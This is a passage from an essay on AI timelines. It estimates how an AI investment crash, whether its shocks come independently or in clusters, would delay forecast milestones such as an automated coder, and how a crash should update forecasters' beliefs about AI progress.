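The last column excludes shocks in the final year before the milestone, because they come too late to affect it. Its figures are still somewhat too high for near milestones, because a milestone reached early in a slump is delayed by less than the full 1.3 years.

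We can roughly apply the last column to the August forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 15 months away, and possible shocks would move it by less than a month. They would move his 90% date, in 2030, by about seven months, and Lifland's median by six or seven months. Lifland's 90% date was 44 years away, so the shift of about 1.3 years would be relatively small. A funding shock therefore matters most for forecast dates that are several years away, but not decades.

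The average can hide very different outcomes. In the simple example, a milestone due in exactly one year has at least an 80% chance of arriving on time, so its median date doesn't change. A milestone due in exactly five years will probably meet a shock, so in the at-most case its median moves by the full 1.3 years.

Shocks may also come in clusters. AI lenders often depend on the same few tenants, and a lender that has just lost money may withdraw again at the next bad news. Suppose every shock extends the slump by two more years and so costs another 1.3 years. Then compare two cases:

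- **Independent shocks:** every year has a 20% chance of a shock, whatever happened before.
- **Clustered shocks:** there is a 25% chance that AI funding is fragile, with a 65% chance of a shock every year. Otherwise it is sturdy, with a 5% chance.

The overall chance in any one year is 20% in both cases. For a milestone due in five years, counting shocks during those five years and ignoring the time chips take to arrive, the results are:

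| | Independent | Clustered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of no delay | 33% | 58% |
| Median delay | 1.3 years | None |
| Average delay | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Chance of a delay of 3.9 years or more | 6% | 19% |

Clustering removes the delay from the median but makes a very long delay about three times as likely. A forecaster who reports only a median would miss this. The clustered case seems closer to how AI funding works, so the possibility of a bust should mainly lengthen the late tail of a forecast.

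### A crash as a cause and as evidence

Besides delaying AI by reducing future compute, a crash may provide information about how fast AI was already improving.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can't be a quick path to AGI if they are in a bubble. But the post also accepts that AI could transform the economy even if the companies building it fail to profit. A crash would therefore be much weaker evidence against a quick path to AGI than the first argument implies, and what it indicates would depend on its cause.

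Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that AI is improving more slowly than most people believe, in which case a milestone will come three years later than it otherwise would. Suppose also that a disappointment-driven crash has a 30% chance of happening this year if AI is improving slowly and a 15% chance otherwise. If the crash happens, the chance that AI is improving slowly rises to 0.075/(0.075 + 0.1125), or 40%. That increase of 15 percentage points makes the expected date later by 0.15 × 3, or 0.45 years. For a disruption-driven crash, the 30% and the 15% are reversed, because AI has to work well to do that much damage.

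| | Disappointment-driven crash | Disruption-driven crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI is improving slowly | Rises from 25% to 40% | Falls from 25% to 14% |
| Effect of the evidence | 0.45 years later | 0.32 years earlier |
| Effect of the lost compute | 1.3 years later | 1.3 years later |
| **Total** | **1.75 years later** | **About 1 year later** |

If a disappointment-driven crash would make you expect slower progress, a year without one should make you expect slightly faster progress. With these numbers, a year without a crash would make the expected date about five weeks earlier.

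Forecasters can easily count one fact twice when making these adjustments. Suppose a forecaster lowered her estimate of AI progress after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. If AI shares then fell because of the same disappointment, she would learn almost nothing new about the technology from the fall. She should add only the delay from any funding that the fall removes. In general, direct measurements of what models can do are better evidence than share prices, which also respond to interest rates and elections.

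She could also double-count a slowdown in investment. The AI Futures Model already assumes that compute growth will slow, so she would need to check how much of that slowdown reflects limits on investment before adding the full effect of a possible shock. She would need to add the full effect to a model that assumed investment would keep growing at its recent pace.

The third mistake would be to conclude from slower progress after a crash that AI had reached its limits. If compute growth halved in 2028, the shortage of chips would slow progress even if AI had not reached its limits. To tell whether it had, forecasters would have to compare actual progress with what they expected from the reduced compute.

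### Would a crash matter much?

Some people expect a crash to slow AI a lot because progress has depended on exponential growth in compute and staff, which depends on exponential growth in investment. The reader who debated this with Todd contrasted AI with the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 without a good way to invest it, so a shortage of money would hardly have held back its phones. AI labs have no such surplus and could use almost any amount of extra compute.

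AI skeptics see a crash as confirmation that the technology is reaching its limits. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that labs can't afford to scale reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, much further because it would need an enormous amount of electricity. It also cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely to lead to AGI. METR's finding counts against this view, because progress at Anthropic sped up without training compute growing correspondingly faster. The finding also weakens the general argument from investment, at least while AI keeps making researchers more productive.

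Others expect only a modest effect. A comment under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 will use up to 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use when it was written, and suggests that the end of a bubble might reduce this by up to a factor of three. If the growth takes five or six years, a factor of three corresponds to a delay of about one year, close to the delays estimated earlier in other ways.

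Forecasts also move by more than this for other reasons. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. Ordinary evidence about AI moved his forecast by about two years in eight months. That is a good reason to spend more effort measuring AI progress than predicting the next crash, though a crash could still greatly affect what happens after 2028.

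The two camps disagree mainly about how close the important milestones are and whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips. Someone who expects AI to take over research in 2027 can believe without contradiction that a crash would hardly affect that date, but someone who expects it in 2032 should take a crash much more seriously.

A crash could also change the politics of AI. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht argues that a bubble can form on top of real progress, and that talk of a bubble can affect public opinion and then spending, even if mistaken. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a crash people would dismiss warnings about powerful AI as sales talk. Governments might then be less willing to restrict research just when labs had less money for it. The doubt loop would slow AI while weakening the backlash loop, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add the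 two delays together.
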